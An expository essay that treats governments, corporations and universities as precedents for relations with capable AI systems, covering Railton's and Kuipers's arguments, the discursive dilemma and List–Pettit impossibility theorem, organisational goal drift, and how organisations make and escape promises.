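# Governments, Corporations and Universities as Precedents for Relations with Non-Human Agents

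## What is the claim that we already live with non-human intelligent agents?

In the 2010s and 2020s, a few writers argued that organisations such as governments, companies, universities, trade unions and churches are already capable non-human agents, and that the experience of living with them bears on how people might live with AI systems. Organisations have their own offices and decision procedures, which continue as the people in them come and go. A university, for example, can outlive its professors and still owe pensions to their widows. The law has long allowed many such bodies to own property and make contracts. The argument about AI builds on a comparison between organisations and artificial creatures that political thinkers have made since at least the seventeenth century.

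The most compact version comes from Peter Railton, a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, wrote that people are "not without experience of highly capable nonhuman agents". His examples are governments, corporations, universities, institutes, unions and political parties. Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Organisations have goals that come from their own purposes, or from what they need in order to survive and flourish. These goals overlap with those of the people who belong to them or whom they affect, but the two sets can differ.
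2. Organisations plan, pursue values and hold themselves to norms (shared rules about how to act). They enter into contracts and alliances, or decline to, and they take on obligations and carry them out. They do this without a unified consciousness and without feelings.
3. Their inner processes are not fully transparent. Someone who asks how an organisation came to act may find no definite decision process and no clear lines of responsibility.
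4. People have nevertheless made "a fair amount of progress" in working with such bodies to mutual benefit. They have done it partly through countervailing institutions, meaning bodies or practices, such as courts, auditors and rivals, that limit a powerful agent from outside.
5. Asking how to reach mutually beneficial and mutually constrained relations with AI systems of higher-than-human intelligence is therefore like asking how people manage such relations with governments and corporations.

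Railton makes this claim in one paragraph of the introduction to a chapter about how AI systems might learn, much as small children do, to notice and respond to ethically relevant features of a situation. He gives no case history of a company or a government, so the claim is a suggestion whose strength depends on evidence from elsewhere.

The suggestion is also fairly modest. Railton calls the whole effort "still a work in progress", and he compares two problems without implying that an AI system is a kind of organisation. In the last of three lectures at Oxford, Railton (2022) gave a mixed account of how the most powerful organisations have behaved. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes had hoped that rulers would see how arbitrary power weakens their own realms, but they ignored his advice and impoverished their countries, and the rebellions continued. Popular governments did better, abolishing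 slavery and extending education, though Railton added that they too can be in peril. He described AI systems as possible "allies", without the standing of persons or moral agents.

### Why mutual constraint might not need emotion

Railton argues that human life under shared norms strictly requires only the abilities to regulate one's own behaviour, represent what others want and know, and form conventions, agreements or commitments. He grants that loyalty, guilt and the wish to be forgiven, which many people see as the basis of promises and fair dealing, greatly strengthen that life. Guilt can hold a person to a promise, but the promise would be just as good if something else held the person to it as reliably.

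Railton illustrates the point with the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate. In his version, each gets three units of value if both cooperate and one unit if both refuse. A player gets more by refusing whatever the other does, so two purely self-interested players both refuse and end up with two units between them instead of six. Railton finds a solution in Hobbes, which is for one party to cooperate first, with no guarantee of a return. Because this exposes that party to a loss, it is a believable sign of good intent, and a second party who can follow the reasoning has grounds to cooperate in turn. The parties need to be able to predict each other and be disposed to open with cooperation and to return it, but they do not need to feel anything. Railton therefore thinks that Hobbes's rules fit states and organisations as well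 as individual human beings.

The same account can cover concern for others. In an interview from the same year, Devolder and Railton discussed a fleet of automatic fishing boats. If each boat's value function (the ranking of outcomes it uses to choose what to do) counts only its own catch, the boats will overfish. But the fleet can learn to fish sustainably if each boat also gives some weight to the others' value functions. On this account, concern "does not have to mean caring with a warm heart".

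Some of Railton's listeners, including the philosopher Jeff McMahan, doubted that AI systems have anything to bargain for. Kiener, in *Peter Railton’s Uehiro Lectures 2022*, reports their objection that satisfying an interest makes its owner better off, and AI systems have no well-being to improve. Railton replied that a system has a genuine interest in whatever advances its objectives. Organisations give his reply some support. A university presumably has no well-being apart from that of its staff and students, yet a city council that wants the university's land will find out what the university is after and negotiate on that basis. Kiener's worry about accountability is harder to answer. Parties to a contract can normally hold each other to account. Companies can at least be taken to court, but AI systems are not yet accountable in any morally relevant sense.

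Railton also notes that Hobbes's rules apply only among agents of roughly equal power. A tenant has far less power than a large property company, and a citizen has far less than a government. Reasonableness on both sides will not be enough in such cases, so the argument depends heavily on the countervailing institutions, which supply some of the force that the weaker party lacks.

### Agents, norms and three kinds of standing

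An agent is something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. Railton takes this definition from computer science and cognitive science, and he explicitly excludes any deeper notion involving consciousness or a sense of self. A rat looking for food in a maze is an agent. In the experiments Railton describes, a rat that comes to a fork mentally searches ahead down one side and then the other before it takes a step. A group agent is an organisation that is itself an agent, over and above the agency of its members.

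A norm is a rule or shared expectation that agents can follow, break and hold one another to. On many subway platforms, for example, people waiting to board let passengers off first. No official needs to arrange this, and the custom varies from city to city. An agent is norm-governed if it can recognise rules and commitments and regulate its own conduct by them.

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A supermarket company, for example, owns the stock on its shelves, and a customer who slips on a wet floor sues the company rather than its shareholders. A moral agent can judge its choices right or wrong and act on that judgment, like someone who hands in a wallet they found because they think it would be wrong to keep it. A conscious being has experiences, like a dog that feels pain from a thorn in its paw.

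Legal personhood, moral agency and consciousness are easy to confuse because most adults today have all three, but they can occur separately. A newborn baby feels hunger and can inherit a house, but it cannot judge right from wrong. A dog feels pain, but the law generally classes it as property. Enslaved adults were conscious and knew right from wrong as well as their owners did, but slave-owning societies commonly denied them the power to own property or go to court. A supermarket company is a legal person, but nearly everyone thinks it feels nothing, and people disagree about whether it can be a moral agent.

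Railton's argument does not depend on resolving that dispute, because it requires organisations to be norm-governed agents but not to be conscious. Their legal personhood would not establish that they are such agents, since a shell company with no staff and no plans is also a legal person.

### From Hobbes's artificial man to AI

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, in the aftermath of the English Civil War. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) recounts that he began it by likening living bodies to machines, with the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. Hobbes argued that if a watch has a sort of artificial life, then human beings can go further and make an artificial man. This artificial man is the state, "of greater stature and strength than the Naturall", which people build for their own protection.

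Hobbes gave his artificial man, the state, power but not intelligence. Runciman, a Cambridge professor of politics, points out that Hobbes nowhere describes the state as a thinking machine. Hobbes believed that groups tend to be stupider than their members, and he wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. The historian George Dyson has read *Leviathan* as a forecast of distributed artificial intelligence, but Runciman rejects this reading. The disagreement matters here because Railton credits organisations with "extraordinary levels of information and problem-solving ability". If Hobbes was right, the state is a precedent for living with something much stronger than any person, but we can learn little from it about living with something more intelligent.

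Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist also at Michigan, argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that corporations, governments, unions and churches are intelligent agents. He used the definition in a leading AI textbook, which counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. He considered these organizations intelligent because they solve problems and decide how best to reach their goals. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases, reports and memos, and most of it in the minds and skills of its members. It reasons through set business processes, or by having the appropriate people check one member's proposal against the company's goals before anyone acts.

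According to Kuipers, companies vary widely in how separate they are from their members. A tiny firm's agency is indistinguishable from its founder's. At the other extreme, Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which it could not have done if the two had been the same agent.

Both steps are weaker than they look. The textbook definition is easy to satisfy, since it also covers a program that reads keystrokes and writes files. The Apple case shows only that the company was something other than Jobs, and it might still have been nothing more than the managers who prevailed over him. Kuipers anticipates this objection and replies that what looks like office politics up close is also how the company makes a decision, much as competition among neurons is how a brain settles on one response. That reply is fair, but it assumes that the company itself makes decisions, which is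 the point at issue. Better evidence would be a case in which the company holds a view that the people inside it do not.

Kuipers is more pessimistic than Railton about feelings. He thinks it unlikely that a corporation is conscious in any meaningful sense, and infers that it cannot feel shame or guilt and so has no conscience. Among people, those feelings provide much of the enforcement that the law does not. A corporation without them may treat legal penalties as part of the cost of doing business. As a remedy, Kuipers tentatively suggests that organisations draw on the moral sense of the people who work in them.

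That remedy raises a problem for the precedent. When an organisation keeps its word because some director would be ashamed to break it, its reliability still depends on a member's feelings. Organisations are therefore poor evidence that norms can hold among agents that have neither feelings nor members with feelings. Railton's general point may still be right, but he would have to support it with the game theory and with experience of artificial systems.

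Runciman mostly adds history. He treats states and corporations as artificial agents, defined by their ability to act, whether or not they can think. Their modern forms appeared from the seventeenth century onwards and spread because people could reproduce them in very different places. Denmark and South Korea both have them, and share little else that would explain why both are prosperous. Runciman calls the resulting transformation of human life "the First Singularity", after the futurists' word for a moment when machines transform the human condition. Life expectancy more than doubled, but the same agents also brought global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage.

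He also notes that states and corporations not only came before AI but built it and now compete to control it, which a simple analogy hides. A person who deals with an AI system will usually also be dealing with a company or a government, so any failure to constrain organisations is likely to carry over to the AI systems they run. Runciman warns that the more closely organisations resemble people, the harder one should look for the differences, or organisations will escape blame for the choices they make on people's behalf.

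Railton's use of the precedent depends on several assumptions about organisations. They must sometimes have goals of their own, so that talk of their goals is not just shorthand for what the board or the majority wants. Their promises and obligations must bind the organisation itself as well as whoever signed. They must be hard to understand at least partly because of how they make decisions, since a court could order them to disclose anything they were only keeping secret. People must also have constrained organisations successfully often enough, and by clear enough methods, for those methods to be worth copying. Finally, AI systems must resemble organisations in the respects that made those methods work.

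## How can an organisation hold a view or a goal that its members do not share?

A group that votes on connected questions one at a time can end up with views that few of its members hold, or even none of them. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges reach these opinions:

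| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge has reasoned badly, but if the court adopts the majority opinion on every question, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is nevertheless not liable.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in 1986, and lawyers came to call the problem the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits older versions to Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers List and Pettit pointed out that the problem can affect any group with connected questions to answer, such as a promotions committee or a party writing its programme. They called the general problem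 the discursive dilemma.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives a stronger example than the court, whose finding of liability a sceptic could explain by saying that it simply sided with Judge 3. Pettit's example rules out that explanation. Three workers own a company together and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and each of them can bear the loss of pay.

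| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker rejects a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one. If the chair takes a vote on each of the three premises and accepts the conclusion that follows from them, the company will give up the pay rise, although all three workers think it should not. In Kuipers's story of Apple firing Steve Jobs, "Apple" could just mean the managers who won. The worker-owned company's view can't be attributed to a winning group in the same way, because none of its members holds that view.

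The example is invented, and few groups vote on a list of premises. Pettit argues that the same problem builds up over time, as a group makes one decision after another. Imagine a political party with three members that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member opposes higher taxes and would pay for defence by cutting other spending. Another opposes higher taxes and would cut defence to pay for other things. The third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's plan is coherent, but majority votes would commit the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes. To balance its budget without borrowing, the party must either overrule the September majority or reverse an earlier decision.

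Pettit argues that any group with a purpose will face such choices, because its past judgments accumulate and restrict what it can consistently say next. A group that ignored them would work against itself and lose the respect of its members and of outsiders. He therefore expects such groups to "collectivize reason", keeping the group's views consistent even when this overrides the members' views. The argument is plausible, but Pettit gives no evidence of how often groups do this, and political parties have won elections on inconsistent programmes. He allows for occasional lapses and claims only that a group that lapsed habitually could not remain a credible agent.

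### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one way of combining opinions, so it is natural to look for a better one. List and Pettit proved that a large class of alternatives fails as well. In their theorem, a set of judgments is rational if it has these properties:

- **Completeness:** for every proposition under discussion, the set includes either the proposition or its negation.
- **Consistency:** it never includes both.
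- **Deductive closure:** it includes every proposition under discussion that follows logically from the others in the set.

They assume that every member is rational in this sense, and they ask for a rule that makes the group rational too. The rule must satisfy three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments, so it cannot depend on the members happening to agree.
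- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person holds which opinions. If two members swapped all their judgments, the result would be the same.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem states that no rule can do all this. It holds for any group of two or more people whose agenda contains at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation.

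The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept both or neither of any two propositions with equally many supporters. Suppose one person accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. Then P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none, and it is irrational either way. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has not accepted.

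A larger odd-numbered group can be formed by adding people in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the argument still works. In an even-numbered group, if half the members accept "P and Q" and the other half reject it, the proposition and its negation have equal support, and the group must accept both or neither.

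The proof does not assume majority voting, so a two-thirds rule fails as well. The condition most open to challenge is systematicity, which List and Pettit called demanding. A court might reasonably want to treat findings of fact differently from its verdict. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that researchers soon set the condition aside as too strong. They then proved impossibility results that require the group to settle each issue separately, but not necessarily in the same way. These results apply only when the issues are sufficiently interconnected, and they replace anonymity with the weaker condition that no single person dictates every outcome. Others have tried changing the logic. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), Porello found that majority voting gives consistent results under some non-classical logics, while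 Wen found that the impossibility persists in logics where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Changing the logic is little help to a court, which has to give reasons that litigants will recognise as valid.

Groups do act fairly rationally, so they must be giving something up, and List and Pettit describe several ways to do this. One is for members to talk until they can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it. In a group with an odd number of members, majority voting then reproduces the opinions of the middle member, which are consistent. But discussion may not produce such an ordering.

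A group can also prevent contradictions by requiring more than a bare majority. If it has k questions to settle, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members is enough. The court has three questions, so it would need more than two-thirds of its three judges, which means all of them. In the example above, the judges disagree on all three questions, so the court would have no view on the contract, the breach or the liability. A group that used this rule would often be unable to act.

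Many companies instead give somebody the authority to keep the group's views consistent. List and Pettit think that directors commonly have this role, though shareholders may revolt. This works, but it weakens the case for a separate group agent. If a chief executive decides everything, the company's view is just the chief executive's view. The discursive dilemma gives the strongest evidence of a separate view where members share power and the group is bound by its past decisions.

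### Voting on reasons or on results

The remaining practical method is to give some propositions priority. In premise-based voting, the group votes on the premises and derives its conclusion from them, as the chair did in the workers' company. In conclusion-based voting, members reason privately and vote only on the result, so the court would let the defendant go and the workers would keep their pay rise. Pettit observes in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deciding by public deliberation does not settle which method a group should use.

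Conclusion-based voting respects what members want done, but the group may have no agreed reason for doing it, as when judges agree on a verdict but disagree about the grounds. Premise-based voting gives the group reasons it can use in its next case, but it can produce a result that everyone dislikes.

The two methods also have different error rates. Suppose each of the three judges has a 70 per cent chance of being right about the contract and the same chance of being right about the breach, all independently. If the defendant is liable, the court reaches that verdict about 61 per cent of the time with premise-based voting and about 49 per cent with conclusion-based voting. If there was a contract but no breach, the court wrongly finds the defendant liable about 17 per cent of the time with premise-based voting and 11 per cent with conclusion-based voting. A court that is especially concerned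 to avoid wrongly holding defendants liable therefore has some reason to vote on the conclusion.

Premise-based voting is also easier to manipulate. Worker 1, who opposes giving up the pay rise, can defeat the proposal by pretending to think that the danger is slight, because that premise then fails by two votes to one. Workers 2 and 3 could do the same with other premises. So the company holds a view its members do not share only while they answer each question honestly and accept the conclusion that follows. Pettit (2023) lists such "individual acquiescence" among the elements of group agency.

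Whoever decides which questions the group settles first, as premises, also has considerable influence over what the group will think. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, a worker who is certain that the pay rise must stay could take that as a premise and infer that the danger is not so serious.

### Depending on members without matching them

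A group can have a view that none of its members has, even though it is made up entirely of those members. List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, without any separate group spirit. In philosophy, one set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot change unless the second does. The picture on a screen, for example, supervenes on its pixels, since nobody can alter the picture without altering some pixel.

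But the match need not hold issue by issue. Imagine a second company in which all three owners reject the pay sacrifice because they all think the danger is trivial. The first company's owners also unanimously reject the sacrifice, yet under premise-based voting the first company gives up its pay rise and the second does not. Both results can be worked out from the voting rule and the owners' votes on all the premises, but not from their views on the sacrifice alone.

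In their later book, *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit therefore call the group's view on the conclusion autonomous. The members' opinions on that question are neither sufficient nor necessary to determine the group's view. This autonomy is limited, because the group still depends on its members for everything it believes, much as a household's total spending depends entirely on individual purchases even if nobody intended the total.

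### Are group agents real, or a way of speaking?

An older account uses a company's structure to explain how it can have intentions of its own. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that every corporation has an "internal decision structure". One part is the organisational chart, which sets out the posts and who answers to whom. The other is a set of rules for recognising which decisions belong to the corporation. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as whether the board voted properly, and others concern whether a decision fits the company's established policies. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the structure as subordinating and combining the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision.

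Suppose a board votes to build a warehouse near a port. One director hopes to impress the chairman and another has a cousin in construction, but the board approves the plan because it fits the company's policy of shortening delivery times. On French's account, the company is building the warehouse to shorten delivery times, even if no director cares much about that.

One objection is that people in companies often decide informally and fill in the official reasons afterwards. If so, the decision structure describes the paperwork better than the decision. It would help to know whether the official reason affects later decisions. If the port closes and new managers cancel the warehouse because it can no longer speed up deliveries, the company is acting on the recorded reason, but if they build it anyway for the cousin's sake, that reason was a pretext.

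List has a more general argument, which does not rely on any particular procedure. He defines an agent much as Railton does. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, then reasons as follows:

1. Social scientists cannot make sense of how some organised groups behave without treating them as agents.
2. If an explanation cannot do without giving something a certain property, that is a provisional reason to believe it really has that property.
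3. So there is a provisional reason to believe that these groups really are agents.

Economists, for example, model firms as pursuing profit, and students of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. But List denies that workers on strike automatically form a group agent, because the strikers' individual aims explain what happens well enough. He also does not think an organisation must be harmonious to count as one. Treating a company as one agent may still best explain its behaviour even when its managers fight bitterly over strategy.

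List's argument depends mostly on its first premise, and a popular model may still be inaccurate. Economists also study firms as collections of people with conflicting incentives, and that sometimes explains more. The argument is strongest where describing only the individuals would leave out something an outsider needs to know.

Several philosophers think talk of group agents is only shorthand. Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that attributing a belief to a group is an indirect way of attributing it to all or most of its members. The workers' company is a problem for this view. If a salesman asked the three owners whether they favoured the sacrifice, all three would say no, and he would wrongly conclude that the company did not intend to buy the guard.

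Manuel Velasquez raised a stronger objection in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), arguing that a central case for corporate agency rests on a version of the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A heap of gravel can weigh a tonne although no pebble does, but it does not follow that the heap is an additional thing alongside the pebbles. Velasquez had argued in 1983 that actions begin with a corporation's members, and that the corporation merely shapes and carries out their intentions. By 2003 he also distinguished the intrinsic intentions of people, who have conscious minds, from the "as-if" intentions that others ascribe to a corporation by analogy or legal decree.

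Pettit replies that a group has everything agency requires if it keeps its judgments consistent, revises them in the light of evidence and acts on them. Neurons are not inherently mental either, so it should not matter that the group consists of people and procedures. He also rejects the charge of double-counting, because a group cannot exist without its members and is something further only in the sense that it can form attitudes that differ sharply from theirs. If real intentions require consciousness, Velasquez is right, and almost nobody would say that a company has them. But Railton's argument can survive this objection because his definition of an agent deliberately leaves out consciousness.

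Kirk Ludwig, in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), tries to show in detail how to do without group agents. On his account, the sentence "the company bought the guard" is true because people in certain roles did certain things, and others accept that those actions count as the company's purchase. A company can outlive its staff because different people fill the roles at different times. This account deals well with ordinary sentences about institutions. It can also describe Pettit's workers, who each accept a procedure and then treat its result as settled. It leaves out any single person who believes the result, but Ludwig would say that no such believer is necessary.

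The most recent criticism is Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), which draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research into how human cooperation evolved. Spiegel argues that what looks like a group agent is a number of people coordinating their intentions. Speaking of a group agent may be convenient, as it is to describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, but physicists can in principle derive those from the motion of particles. Spiegel also finds the argument from the impossibility theorem circular. When the members' votes do not combine into a consistent view, one could conclude that they have failed to form a group view. The members may accept some output anyway, or adjust the rules until they can agree on one, and neither would create a new mind.

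The comparison with gases does not settle the matter, because physicists who can derive a gas's temperature from its particles still think that the gas has a temperature. Similarly, a full account of the workers' votes would explain the company's decision without showing that the company made no decision. Spiegel is more convincing in saying that the theorem cannot create an agent. The theorem shows that a rational group view must sometimes depart from members' views on particular questions, but not that any actual group has achieved a rational view.

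Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how people can decide to reason as a group unless they are already a group that can make decisions. Companies, at least, have a fairly ordinary way around this problem. A lawyer drafts the rules, each founder signs them for their own reasons, and the group doesn't need to decide anything until the rules are in force.

Much of this dispute makes little difference to Railton's argument, which requires that outsiders cannot simply infer an organisation's aims from those of its members. Spiegel and Ludwig could accept that and still deny that the organisation is an agent in addition to its members. The dispute matters more when somebody has to decide whether to blame the organisation or the people in it.

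### How goals drift

The discursive dilemma mostly concerns judgments. Organisations can also come to pursue goals that their founders or members did not choose, and this usually happens without a vote.

The sociologist Robert Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* describes one way. An office needs its staff to behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for doing so. The staff eventually value the rules for their own sake. In cases the rule-makers did not foresee, they apply the rule even though doing so defeats the rule's purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole on an American expedition. The US Department of Labor ruled that Balchen could not yet become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous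 residence in the United States.

Later fieldwork supports Merton, so the evidence for the pattern is not limited to one odd ruling. In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Peter Blau describes a state employment agency that judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. They rushed through interviews and spent too little time finding people jobs. When the agency began counting job placements as well, some interviewers started hiding vacancies from their colleagues. The service could get worse without anyone wanting that, because the interviewers had ordinary reasons to care about their own figures, which the agency used as a proxy for its goal.

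An organisation can also lose its goal by achieving it. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, better known as the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. It paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. Polio cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 1,000 in 1962. The foundation stayed open and turned in 1958 to other problems, especially birth defects, and later to premature birth.

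The paid staff had jobs to protect, which gave the organisation a motive to preserve itself. But it also had a national network of volunteers and experience in funding medical research, which it would have been wasteful to throw away. The sociologist David Sills, who studied its volunteers in the 1950s, wrote of the "succession" of goals, which is a fairer description than displacement. The new goal was public, and people who disliked it could stop giving. Even so, someone who gave a dime in 1940 to defeat polio had helped to build an organisation that later pursued a different goal.

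The economist William Niskanen offered a more cynical theory in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, since salary, reputation and power tend to grow with it. The bureau is the only supplier of its service and knows its costs better than the legislature does. It can therefore make the legislature a single offer of a set amount of service for a set budget.

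Suppose a legislature values Q safety inspections at 100Q − Q², and each inspection costs 60. The best number is 20, which gives benefits of 1,600 for a cost of 1,200. The bureau proposes 40 inspections for 2,400. The legislature values them at 2,400, so it has no reason to prefer having none, and it accepts. The bureau produces twice the best number of inspections and uses up the gain of 400 that the legislature could have had. In Niskanen's simplest model, with benefits and costs of this general shape, the bureau always produces twice the best amount, unless extra output stops having value to the legislature before that point.

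The evidence counts against the theory's assumptions. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that US federal employees in fast-growing agencies gained little extra salary compared with those elsewhere. Legislatures can also audit bureaus, compare their costs and refuse their offers. Patrick Dunleavy, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), argued that senior officials often prefer interesting policy work in a small office near the centre of power to running a large department. This would help explain why British officials went along with moving much of their departments' routine work into separate agencies from 1988. Niskanen himself later shifted the emphasis from the total budget to the discretionary part, which is what remains after the bureau has paid for the service it promised.

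Even if Niskanen had been right, his theory would be poor evidence that a bureau has a goal of its own. In his theory, the bureau expands because the person in charge wants it to, so someone inside it holds the goal, even though it differs from the legislature's and the public's.

The economist Howard Bowen's account of universities is closer to what happened in Pettit's company. In *The Costs of Higher Education* (1980), Bowen argued that universities pursue excellence, prestige and influence, and that there is no limit to what they could usefully spend on these. Each university therefore raises all the money it can and spends all it raises. A chemist wants a better laboratory, the librarian wants more journals and the dean wants smaller classes. None of them needs to want total spending to rise, but the university acts as if that were its goal, because nobody has both the job and the motive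 to say that it has enough money.

Bowen supported this by finding that apparently similar institutions spent very different amounts per student. If teaching had a fixed cost, one would expect their spending to be more similar. Robert Archibald and David Feldman, in *Why Does College Cost So Much?* (2011), put more weight on wages, which rise with those in the rest of the economy even though teaching is hard to speed up. The prices of other services that depend on highly educated people, such as dentistry, have also risen quickly for this reason. This pressure is outside universities' control, and it explains much of the long-run rise in their costs without assuming that they are unusually eager for money. It does not explain why similar universities spend such different amounts.

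## How does an organisation speak and make promises in its own name?

A university may take out a thirty-year loan to build a new laboratory. By the time the last repayment is due, the president who signed for the loan and most of the trustees who approved it will probably have retired. The lender accepts this because the university itself owes the money.

For that to work, the university must first have the power to make this kind of contract. An organisation's powers come from a charter, a statute or its own constitution, and a promise that goes beyond them can be worthless. In the 1980s the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham entered into hundreds of interest-rate swaps, many of which were in effect bets that rates would fall. Rates rose, and in 1991 the House of Lords ruled that English councils had no power to make such contracts. The banks therefore could not enforce them, even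 though council officers had signed them in the usual way. Parliament has stopped British companies from using this defence against most outsiders.

Somebody must also have authority to use the power. In a company, the board normally has this authority and can delegate some of it to managers. Outsiders rarely see the board's minutes, so courts let them rely on appearances. In *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), a company's directors borrowed from a bank, and the company later objected that its shareholders had not properly authorised the loan. The judges held that the bank could assume the company had followed its internal procedures.

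Rules of attribution determine when an individual's act, such as signing a contract, counts as the organisation's. A director who has authority to sign for a company makes the company a party to the contract and normally owes nothing personally. A clerk who signs without real or apparent authority does not bind the company unless it later adopts the contract.

None of these rules depends on whether the members agree with the promise. If the chair of Pettit's worker-owned company orders the safety guard, the company owes the price, even though all three owners thought it should keep the pay rise instead. The company still owes the money after the owners leave, because they never owed it themselves.

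### A debt from 1648

On 15 May 1648 a Dutch water board, the Hoogheemraadschap Lekdijk Bovendams, issued a bond for 1,000 guilders to Niclaes de Meijer. The board managed dykes and canals along part of the lower Rhine, and it used the money to pay workers at a new set of piers. It promised 5 per cent interest for ever. According to Yale University's *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age* (2015), the rate fell to 3.5 per cent and then to 2.5 per cent before the century ended.

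Yale bought the bond for its rare book library in 2003. It paid €24,000, according to a Bloomberg report reposted in College Insurrection's *Yale gets interest from 1648 Dutch bond* (2015). Also in 2003, a Yale finance professor, Geert Rouwenhorst, took the bond to the Netherlands and collected 26 years of back interest. In 2015 the curator Timothy Young went to collect another twelve years of interest and received €136.20.

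The sum is correct. At 2.5 per cent, 1,000 guilders earns 25 guilders a year, or just over €11.34 at the fixed rate of 2.20371 guilders to the euro. Twelve payments of that amount, each rounded up to €11.35, total €136.20. At the original 5 per cent, Yale would have received about twice as much.

The original board no longer exists either. A larger authority, De Stichtse Rijnlanden, took over its work and debts. Xataka On's *400 Years Ago, a Dutch Company Issued a Bond* reports that the new authority still lists a similar bond from 1624 among its liabilities. The creditor need not be a particular person either. De Meijer's bond belongs to its bearer, so the authority pays whoever presents the document, and the old board kept no register of owners. By 1944 the goatskin had no room left for recording payments, so somebody added a sheet of paper. The library now sends only the paper to the Netherlands.

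The bond is weaker evidence than it seems that organisations keep their word. Eleven euros a year is almost nothing to the authority, and Yale bought the bond, which is mainly a historical curiosity, for more than 2,000 times that amount. Only five such bonds from the board are known to exist. Rouwenhorst and his colleague William Goetzmann wrote that bad finances, government recall, wars and revolutions cut most perpetual loans short, and they credited the water boards' survival to their financial independence from central government. The same Yale collection has a Dutch East India Company bond, issued around 1622, that no longer pays anything. If the holders had no say in the cuts to the interest rate, the board broke half of its promise within about fifty years.

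### Ways out of a promise

An organisation's legal separateness from its members lets its debts outlive them and also protects them from those debts. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they put into a company but usually no more. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, turned his business into a company and held all but six of its shares. His wife and children held the rest. When the company failed, the liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. The House of Lords ruled in 1897 that he did not have to, because the company was a different legal person from him, however completely he controlled it.

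A company can also cease to exist. When one body absorbs another, as happened with the water board, the debts normally pass to the successor. In a liquidation, the creditors share whatever is left and the rest of the debt goes unpaid. The British construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018 with liabilities of about £7 billion and £29 million in cash. Once it could not keep the promises its pensioners had relied on, no person had a duty to keep them, although a national protection fund made up much of the pensioners' loss.

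Even a healthy company can often pay damages instead of doing what it promised. Suppose a joinery firm agrees to make doors for a school for £20,000, and a hotel then offers £30,000 for the same workshop time. The school can buy equivalent doors elsewhere for £24,000. If the firm drops the school, it owes £4,000 in damages and still comes out £6,000 ahead, while the school gets its doors for a net £20,000, as it expected. Economists call this efficient breach. In English and American law, courts order performance in some cases, such as sales of land, but money is the usual remedy. The firm's motive for breaking the contract generally does not affect the amount it owes. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, whose doctoral research at the University of Pennsylvania was described in Omnia, pointed out that this conflicts with most people's view of promises, since few would accept cash from a friend as full amends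 for a betrayal.

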